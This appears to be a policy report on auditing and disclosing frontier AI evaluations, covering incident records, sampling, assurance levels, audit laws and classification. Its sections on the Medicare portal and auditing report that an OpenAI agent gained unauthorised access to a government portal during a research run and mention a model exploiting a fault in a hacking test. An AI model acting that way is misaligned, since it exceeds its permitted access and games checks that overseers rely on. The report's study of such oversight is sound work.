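OpenAI's public account changed as the investigation continued, and its 21 July announcement carries updates dated 29 July and 26 August. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that dated corrections, unlike silent changes, preserve what an organisation knew and why its account changed. The same rule works for a review record. Staff who find a mistake should add a new entry and leave the old one in place.

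### The Medicare portal

Australia learned about a similar incident much later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages the government released in November.

The access took place early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June UTC). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

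OpenAI had documented the incident within 54 days of the access, and it emailed the agency 29 days after that, 83 days after the access. OpenAI could discover the access in August because it had kept records of the June runs, but those records were of no use to Australia until the company shared its findings.

Hugging Face had noticed its own breach and could compare its evidence with OpenAI's, but the Australian government hadn't detected the access. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

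According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A short warning in August would have let the agency repair the portal about four weeks earlier, though a detailed report may well have been more useful to it.

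A numbered incident log, unlike a hash chain, might have made OpenAI send the email sooner if OpenAI had sent each entry to an outside custodian as soon as staff made it. The custodian would have known in August that OpenAI had found the access, and could have asked whether the company had told Services Australia. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations.

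## Having the record checked by independent auditors

An outside custodian can show that nobody has changed a review record, but someone still has to check whether it is true. An independent auditor traces public claims back to the raw data and raw data forward to the public claims, reruns some of the tests, and interviews the people who made the decision.

### Checking the file

Suppose the imagined company's system card reports that its model solved 12 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test. To check this, an auditor finds the evaluation record behind the claim and regrades the transcripts of the 50 first attempts, six of which should be successes. If the auditor counts eight, the company may have made a mistake, or the auditor may have counted the two attempts in which the model exploited a fault in the test.

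Tracing back covers only the claims that the company chose to make, so the auditor also starts with entries in the testing software's logs and follows each one forward to the evaluation record, the committee's summary and the system card. If the 22 per cent score for five attempts reached the committee but not the public, this would reveal the omission.

The company's own reviewer reran ten tasks and got the original result on nine. An auditor would pick different tasks, without telling the company in advance, and run them on the stored build. Some mismatches are normal because a model doesn't respond identically every time, so the auditor should decide beforehand how many to accept.

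The auditor would interview the five committee members separately, asking what each had read before voting. Their answers might reveal that a document is missing from the file, or that there was pressure to meet a launch date. But people forget, and they know which answers would make them look careful. Under the PCAOB's AS 1215, financial auditors can use an oral explanation to clarify written evidence in their own files, but the explanation by itself isn't persuasive evidence that they did the work.

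### What the auditor has to write down

AS 1215 requires a file that an experienced auditor from outside the engagement can follow, and the amended version, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, keeps this requirement. The standard defines an experienced auditor as someone who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry. An evaluation record held to the same standard wouldn't have to explain what a token is, but it should state which model version was tested.

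Although AS 1215 doesn't apply to AI audits, several of its other rules would suit them. The auditor must keep significant information that contradicts the final conclusion, and team members who disagree with that conclusion should record their disagreement. The file must also identify the items in a sample precisely enough for someone else to find them, for example by giving the first invoice number and the interval between selections.

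The PCAOB gives auditors 14 days after the release of their report to assemble the final file, which they must keep for seven years. They can add to it later if they give the date, their name and the reason, but they can't delete anything. With a file like this, a second auditor can check the first one's work even if the public sees only a page of conclusions.

### Sixty records without a defect

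Auditors seldom have time to check everything, so they take samples. Suppose a company's file contains 5,000 test runs, and an auditor picks 60 at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If a share *p* of all the runs were defective, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The upper bound is the defect rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

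The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 4.9 per cent of the runs in the file, or about 240 runs, are defective. A single defect in the sample would raise the bound to about 7.7 per cent. The auditor would have to check 299 runs without finding a defect to lower the bound to 1 per cent.

Random samples are poor at catching a few deliberate changes. If somebody had altered five of the 5,000 transcripts, a sample of 60 would include at least one only about 6 per cent of the time. Auditors can improve their chances by also checking every record of an important kind, just as a financial auditor might inspect every payment over $10,000. For a hacking test, they could check every successful run and every run the testers excluded.

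The 4.9 per cent bound applies only to the runs in the file. The auditor's sample cannot include runs that nobody recorded or tests that nobody ran. The company could have 5,000 flawless records of hacking tests without ever having checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the sample would not reveal the gap. To find it, the auditor has to compare the tests in the file with the dangers that the company has committed to test for in its safety framework, and consider whether the framework leaves out any dangers.

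### Who does the checking

The people who might do this work differ in how far they depend on the company, what they can see and what they know.

| Checker | Independence | Access | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Works for the company but reports to its board | Potentially the widest, all year round | Knows the company well, may lack specialists in dangerous abilities |
| Hired auditor | Separate organisation, but the company usually chooses and may pay it | Whatever the contract allows | Varies, and specialists are scarce |
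| Embedded evaluator | Depends on who pays and who can end the arrangement | Can watch decisions as staff make them | Often strong on models, may know less about company governance |
| Government tester | No commercial tie, but open to political pressure | Mainly the model, sometimes with classified information | Often strongest on national security |

Gomez and colleagues describe how internal audit could work at a frontier AI company. A chief audit executive proposes which risks to examine, and the board approves the plan. The company can use its own staff, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a combination led by an employee, because the company can then keep its most sensitive material in-house and bring in outside specialists for the rest.

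They also compare how quickly different findings go out of date. A finding about a model's safeguards may not stay accurate for long, because people keep discovering new jailbreaks. Rules about who can approve or stop a release change less often and cost less to audit. A company might therefore audit its release process once a year but retest its models much more often.

Internal auditors may hesitate to criticise the people who run the company, especially if its founder dominates the board. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit alone independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Internal audit can still benefit outsiders because it can catch problems earlier. For example, if internal auditors tell the board in January that a test is missing, the board can order the test before the release, whereas an outside auditor may not arrive until March.

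Embedded evaluators would work inside the company for longer than an ordinary audit lasts. The METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices had a briefer, narrower version of this access.

Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than most private evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees. They estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialised institutes. Most of these evaluations examined models, so few of the evaluators would have had much practice checking how a committee reached its decision.

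### What twelve companies promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for audit commitments in the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, including those on audits, and two others reviewed all the scores.

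OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, for placing its framework under its existing internal audit procedures. Commitments to external audits were more common. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for promising annual audits of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for promising roughly annual third-party reviews, but these would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

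A company that scored zero may still have internal auditors, because Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks and could not give credit for anything the companies did without mentioning it there. According to Gomez and colleagues, internal audit is standard at publicly listed firms, so Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA almost certainly have it. They probably scored zero because their frameworks don't commit these auditors to examining AI risk. A smaller private company such as Magic may not have an internal audit department.

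The study also has the opposite weakness, because a company could score well for a promise it doesn't keep, or for hiring an incompetent auditor. Scoring the wording required judgement, although Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for every score. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's top score on external audits. Anthropic's scores are out of date because they are based on a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

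No company promised to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and without suppression. All twelve scored zero on that criterion.

### Levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different degrees of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
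|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | More of the model's workings, decision records, staff from several departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results, policies that staff don't follow | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
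| 3: high | Several years, possibly several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the auditor's monitoring tools |
| 4: very high | Continuous, possibly several million dollars a year | Everything, with surprise inspections by more than one team | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

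Suppose the imagined company had left a January hacking test with a bad result out of the file. A level 1 auditor would largely accept the company's list of tests and would probably miss the omission. A level 2 auditor would have samples of the testing logs and records of the company's computer use, and might notice three unexplained days of activity. A level 3 auditor would have a complete account of the company's computer use and should be able to trace the test.

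Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 1 was already possible in January 2026. They expected level 2 to become feasible in the first half of that year if companies and auditors invested in it, and level 3 perhaps in early 2027. Several co-authors work for organisations that conduct evaluations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from wider auditing. Still, Brundage and colleagues openly describe what each level would miss.

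The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. A favourable audit of the model on sale provides little evidence about an internal version with weaker safeguards. The audit can also go out of date within days if staff change a filter or give the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state which model version and settings each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when these change significantly. If the imagined company turned off the monitor in June, an audit conclusion from March would lapse.

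### Laws that require or regulate audits

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The annual audits become compulsory a year later. They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

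The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. But the auditor will verify compliance, so the value of the audit will depend partly on what the company has committed to do. An auditor can easily check whether a company stopped a release at a score of 20 per cent, but can verify little about a promise to "consider" stopping. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks used such discretionary language for significant decisions.

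Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for the cost of a level 2 audit is also about $1 million, so the first penalty alone may not persuade a rich company to pay for a thorough audit. Bad publicity and the higher penalty for repeat violations may be stronger incentives.

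California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026 and requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors can carry out audits covered by the law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

Registered auditors must not have financial or personal interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have banned them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. Without this waiting period, an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the company right after finishing a favourable report.

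The governor signed SB 813 on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law.

By December 2026, none of these laws had forced a developer to undergo an audit. The first compulsory audits in Illinois may take place a year before California has to open its register, so customers may not be able to use the register to check the first auditors' credentials.

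### Voluntary promises

Commitments made in September 2026 could bring outsiders in sooner. Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported.

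These announcements show what the companies promised, but only later evidence can show whether they kept their word. Customers should look for who the evaluator or auditor is, when they start, which documents and meetings they can access, and whether they have the right to publish. Without these details, "embedded evaluator" could mean someone who reads the release committee's papers all year or someone who visits for a week under supervision.

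### Payment and access

Auditors may be reluctant to criticise a company that can replace them. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, audits can become a rubber stamp. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't fully solve this problem, because the auditor may still hope for another contract next year.

Philanthropic funding doesn't remove the problem either, because an evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs access to its next model. A similar pressure, METR's wish not to put off other companies, influenced its Hugging Face report.

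In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its revenue. There are so few frontier developers that a firm specialising in auditing them would struggle to stay below that level. With six clients paying equal fees, it would get almost 17 per cent of its revenue from each. It could take on other work, but might then have less time to build expertise in frontier models.

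Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay the auditors instead. Insurers want an accurate picture of the risks because they lose money when they underestimate them, but they may care less about disasters that their policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. If the company keeps paying, its board or a regulator could at least choose the auditor and sign it to a multi-year contract, so that managers couldn't dismiss it over one critical report.

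### Confidential contracts and unpublished reports

Auditors often need to see material that would help thieves or competitors, so some confidentiality is reasonable. Auditors can read the most sensitive files at the company's offices, on its computers, and agree to penalties for leaks. For classified tests, they would also need security clearances. Confidentiality becomes a problem when a contract also covers the auditor's conclusions or identity. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies sometimes don't disclose who audited them.

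Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for an auditor who accepts weak terms. The contracts could keep technical details confidential while guaranteeing the auditor's right to report what the audit covered, what the company refused to show and what the auditor concluded. If the company withholds records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can.

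A full audit report may contain details that shouldn't be public, but a company that writes its own summary can leave out the criticism. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor certify that the summary is fair. They also cite a case in which METR read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

Companies may be less willing to invite auditors if they expect embarrassing headlines. This argument for secrecy will be weaker in Illinois from 2028, when large developers can no longer decline audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as setting rules for accessing, retaining and publishing audit results, so some findings should reach the public.

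Even a short summary can be useful if it is specific. "The auditor found no significant problems" would tell the imagined company's customers almost nothing. They could learn much more from three sentences like these:

- "In March we regraded all 50 first attempts on build 0117 and agreed with the company's score of 12 per cent."
- "We did not test the monitor."
- "The company refused to show us its computing bills for January, so we cannot rule out unrecorded tests."

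## Deciding what to withhold and what to publish

Auditors, developers writing system cards, and governments that test models all have to decide which test details are safe to publish. Even a short summary of a hacking test requires this decision. They should decide separately for each kind of detail, because a good reason to hide the test questions is rarely a good reason to hide how many there were or who read the results.

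### Reasons for secrecy and what they cover

The most obvious danger is that a record will help an attacker. A transcript of a successful break-in is close to a set of instructions, and criminals can use a list of the attacks that a monitor missed to decide what to try. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models calls such knowledge an information hazard, meaning that its existence or disclosure could cause harm. One of the card's biology tests therefore includes questions about engineering harmless organisms.

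A hacker would benefit mainly from the tasks, the transcripts and the known weaknesses of safeguards. A total score reveals much less, because anyone who can buy the model can test how well it hacks. The number of attempts and the name of the person who approved the release would not help a hacker.

Testers also keep questions secret so that the test stays valid. If a model has already seen the questions, its score can't be fully trusted, a problem Google DeepMind (2026) describes as benchmark contamination. Anthropic found a similar problem in the Claude 4 tests, where models could get very high scores on some computational biology tasks by searching the literature or recalling their training, without doing the analysis the test was meant to measure.

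Contamination is a reason to hide questions, answers and perhaps grading code, but a weaker reason to hide the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold could pick a model version that scored just below it, but only if it could run the test or a very similar one. Testers can publish a test's questions once they retire it.

Companies have the least choice about publishing nuclear weapons information, because US law restricts it. The restriction applies to the test questions, the correct answers and any dangerous replies from the model, but it needn't cover the fact that a test took place or the model's error rate.

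Another argument for confidentiality is that developers share more when they can rely on it. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic voluntarily gave both government bodies access to its systems at various stages of development. The company might have refused if it had expected competitors to read about its unfinished models. Nobody can measure how much access governments would lose by publishing more, and companies have an interest in exaggerating the loss.

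This argument applies to what the developer handed over, such as training details and harness code. The testers produced the verdict themselves, and publishing it would not usually reveal a trade secret, although it might embarrass the company.

Commercial secrecy can also make results harder to verify. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, concludes that outsiders can't independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods.

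Finally, a government may want to learn about a new offensive ability before its rivals do. If a model can break into widely used equipment, officials need time to repair their own networks, and intelligence agencies may want to use the ability. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the American order of June 2026 combines a classified benchmarking process with a clearinghouse that coordinates repairs to software flaws.

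The wish for early warning can justify withholding even an evaluation's verdict, which the other arguments for secrecy rarely can. But this justification doesn't last long, because rivals can test a model themselves once it is on sale. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download, and NIST published findings. Keeping them secret would have done little to stop attackers, and defenders would have known less. While secrecy gives officials time to prepare, hospitals and power companies, which also have networks to repair, don't know they should be preparing.

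### Classification in the United States

Developers cannot decide for themselves whether to publish information that officials have classified. The main classification rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They were still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system.

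An official can classify new information only if all four of these conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify. The president, the vice president, agency heads and certain other officials have it, and some of them can delegate it in writing.
- The government owns or controls the information, or the information was produced by or for the government.
- It concerns one of eight listed subjects, which include technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction.
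- The official has determined that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. If officials have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must not classify it. If their doubt is only about the level, they must choose the lower one.

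The condition about ownership and control matters to AI companies. If the imagined company tests its own model with its own questions, the government normally doesn't control the result, so officials couldn't classify it under the order. They might be able to classify a score on a secret government test. A contractor who produces something that may need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

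Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to restrain competition, or to prevent embarrassment to "a person, organization, or agency". That wording would cover an AI developer. Officials couldn't lawfully classify a bad result just because it would hurt a favoured company, or because the government's own testers had made mistakes. But a document can be both embarrassing and dangerous to release, and an outsider who can't read it can't tell which was the reason for classifying it.

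The order already requires something like field-by-field disclosure. Each classified document must show which portions are classified and at what level. When classified information makes up a small part of a document, officials must put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. A ten-page evaluation with one classified page should therefore become nine unclassified pages and an addendum. The agency could still decline to publish the nine pages, but it couldn't cite classification as the reason.

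Officials must also set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If they can't determine an earlier end point, the default is ten years, and they can extend it to 25. A model tested in 2026 will probably be obsolete long before 2036, so an event such as the repair of a software flaw would usually make more sense than the ten-year default.

Nuclear weapons data, which the law calls Restricted Data, fall under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 rather than Executive Order 13526. Lawyers often describe such data as "born secret" because the Act restricts them from the moment they exist, without an official having to classify them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* calls this the most notable exception in a system that otherwise rests almost entirely on executive orders. A president who can rewrite the order alone would need Congress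 to change the Act.

Classification is less strict in practice than the rules require. In 2017, the most recent year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, in which people reuse or summarise information that is already classified. With more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, a single bad decision can be repeated many times. In October 2026 the deputy secretary of war, Steve Feinberg, wrote that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

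People who hold classified information can challenge its classification. They filed hundreds of challenges in 2017 and won 8 per cent of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). The low success rate may mean that most of the disputed decisions were sound, or that agencies are reluctant to admit mistakes.

Members of the public can ask for a declassification review instead, but they may wait a long time. The panel that hears final appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and ISOO attributes over half of them to agencies that missed their deadlines. In its latest report to Congress, the Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, complained that records about the September 11 attacks remained classified after more than two decades, against the wishes of the 9/11 Commission. The board blamed wider failings in the declassification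 process (PIDB, 2026). A model will probably be off the market before the public can learn from declassified files why it was released.

### A procedure for each field

A developer or agency can avoid one label for the whole file by working through it in five steps.

1. Split the record into fields, each small enough that the same reason for secrecy applies to all of it.
2. Ask what disclosure would add to what an attacker already knows or could easily find out, and how long the advantage would last.
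3. Ask what the public could no longer check if the field were missing.
4. Choose the most open option that deals with the danger, and record who chose it, why, and when someone will review the choice.
5. Read all the fields marked for publication together, in case they reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

There are six options for the fourth step:

| Option | How it works | What to watch for |
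|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can read the field | Details that belong in a separate field |
| Summary | A general description replaces the details | A summary that leaves out bad news |
| Range | A band replaces an exact number | A band that includes the threshold, which would hide whether the model passed |
| Delayed release | The field becomes public on a set date or after a set event | An event that may never happen |
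| Access for cleared readers | People with a security clearance, or a confidentiality contract for company secrets, can read it | Readers who depend on the organisation they are checking |
| Confirmation that the item exists | The public learns only that something has been withheld | A description too vague for anyone to request the item |

Even the last option gives readers something to ask about, and California's SB 53 already requires developers to describe their redactions where they can. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists one item as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers learn that an appendix exists but not what it is about. American agencies can disclose even less, because the classification order lets them refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself classified.

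Restricting a file to cleared readers works only if those readers can get it. Congressional committees are obvious candidates, but on 20 November 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). The order may apply to OpenAI and Google, which both have agreements with the Pentagon. Members of Congress have called it unlawful, and the courts may have to decide.

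### A cyber evaluation in ten fields

To illustrate the procedure, suppose that three of the 50 tasks in the imagined company's hacking test use a flaw in a real router that the manufacturer hasn't yet fixed.

| Field | What an attacker would gain | How long it would matter | What the public loses if it is hidden | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test content | Practice material, which a developer could also use for training | Until the test is retired | Any check that the tasks are realistic | Access for cleared readers |
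| Router flaw | A way into real networks | Until owners install the repair | A warning to those owners | Delayed release |
| Transcripts | Attacks set out step by step | Possibly years | Any check on the grading | Confirmation that all 253 exist, with access for cleared readers |
| Method | Prompts that draw out better attacks, but little from the harness version or token budget | Months | Evidence of how hard the testers tried | Summary of the prompts, the rest in full |
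| Threshold | Almost nothing while the tasks are secret | Until the test is retired | The standard for judging the score | Full release |
| Sample size | Nothing | Not applicable | The means to calculate the uncertainty | Full release |
| Score | Little from the total, more from scores by type of target | Until a better model is on sale | The main finding | Total in full, scores by target as ranges |
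| Error rate | Nothing | Not applicable | Whether the result settles the claim | Full release |
| Verdict | A hint that the model is worth trying or stealing | Mostly until release | Whether the company followed its own standard | Full release |
| Decision-maker | Nothing about hacking | Not applicable | Someone to hold responsible | Full release |

Readers of the public version would learn that the test was inconclusive and that M. Lindqvist approved the release anyway. They would also have the numbers to check whether the test was inconclusive, and none of this information would help anyone break into a network.

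The method was the hardest field to decide whether to publish. A prompt that raises the success rate from 12 to 30 per cent is useful to criminals, but outsiders need some account of it to judge how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. The company could publish how many days the testers spent on prompts and how much the score rose, and show the prompts themselves to an auditor.

The verdict would also be more sensitive if the model had failed, because thieves might want a model that its maker considered too dangerous to sell. The company might reasonably improve its security before announcing that result. But if it publishes every pass immediately and delays every failure, people will soon infer a failure from any delay. It should therefore set the timetable before the test and follow it whatever the result. Publishing a commitment to the verdict on the day it is reached would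 let readers check later that the company hadn't changed the verdict while they waited.

### What testers have published

When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it published the sample sizes, token budget and main limits of the test, but not exactly which newer checkpoint it tested. A version number would have helped attackers very little, so the omission is hard to justify on security grounds, though Anthropic may have had commercial reasons for wanting it.

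Anthropic took a similar approach to biology in the Claude 4 card. One test had 33 questions on biological weapons, written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte. The threshold was to match or beat experts on more than 80 per cent of them, or 27 questions, and both models beat the experts on 17. The card reports these numbers and that human grading made the scores unreliable, but its account of the test doesn't include the questions. Readers can see how far the models were from the threshold without learning anything about weapons.

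Nuclear tests required more secrecy. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

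After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's account of the project, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with the company's staff. They used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless.

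Because Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and the NNSA couldn't share its secrets, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic published the method and the main results. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

Anthropic's account doesn't report what the NNSA found in its year of testing, so the public can judge how well one safeguard did in a preliminary test, but not how dangerous the models would be without it. One sentence on whether the models gave useful help beyond what is in public sources would have filled most of this gap. If the answer was yes, the NNSA might have had good reason to delay publishing that sentence until the safeguard was running.

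Readers can also use the published figures to check how much the absence of false alarms in the test shows. With no false alarms, the only errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed. These made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If it was 300, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 per cent of harmless prompts could still raise no false alarms in a test of that size. In real use, the classifier did raise false alarms on conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic reported these too, and found that a second tool, which reviewed flagged conversations together, identified them correctly.

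Technology may reduce how much either side has to reveal. On 27 March 2026 CAISI agreed to do research with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on testing AI when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists intellectual property, data protection and national security as possible reasons for confidentiality. The work uses OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (2026). NIST's announcement contains no test results, so it does not show that the method works.

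OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic that used secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that hide data from the machine's other users. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced an evaluation of a Gemini Flash Lite model, which it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of its class. The testers ran confidential benchmarks inside a protected environment so that the questions couldn't later be used to improve a model's score. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute as the sources of the private prompts.

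If such systems become routine, developers and testers will find it harder to argue that they must hide a score to protect the questions or the model. But the public will still have to take the testers' word that the hidden questions were good, and someone will have to decide to publish the score.

### When harmless details combine

Defenders of secrecy object that checking each field separately before disclosure isn't enough, because details that are harmless alone can reveal a secret together. For example, Anthropic's account doesn't give the share of harmful prompts in its test, but anyone can calculate it from two published percentages. That figure was harmless, but others calculated this way might not be.

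Suppose the imagined company reports that its model did best against routers and that it is withholding details of one flaw. A week later, a router manufacturer issues an urgent update without explaining why. An attacker who reads both announcements can guess whose routers have the flaw and attack owners who haven't installed the update.

Under the US classification order, officials can classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must itself meet the normal standards for classification, and the individual items must not reveal it on their own.

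Critics can answer that the argument has no natural limit, because any fact might be useful to someone who already knows enough other facts. An official could claim that even the sample size would help a foreign intelligence service when combined with other information, and the public couldn't disprove this without seeing that information. Taken far enough, the argument would justify hiding all ten fields, including the name of the person who approved the release.

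Both sides have a point, but the order's conditions suggest a way to limit the argument. Anyone who wants to withhold a detail that is harmless alone should write down which other details it would combine with, what an attacker could conclude from them, what damage would follow, and when the danger would end. An independent reader with clearance can then test the claim by giving the published fields to a colleague who doesn't know the secret. If the colleague works it out, the company should remove the detail that the public will miss least. In the router case, that detail is the score by type of target, and the company can still publish the threshold, the sample size and the verdict.

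This test can't account for what other people publish later, such as the manufacturer's announcement, which the company didn't control. Some leaks will therefore get through. Technical details, such as the type of equipment or the date testers found a flaw, justify extra caution because they are much more likely to cause leaks than a sample size or a name.

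## The classified review of American frontier models since June 2026

By May 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, was already testing frontier models and publishing some of the results. It had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them in classified settings. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with it since the Biden administration, and in May it announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

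CAISI published reports voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. The government had also withheld test results without classifying them. In 2025 WIRED reported that officials had never published a government red-teaming study in which outsiders tried to make AI systems misbehave.

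### What the order provides for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

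The benchmark measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but the order does not make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the order gives a developer no right to learn its own model's score.

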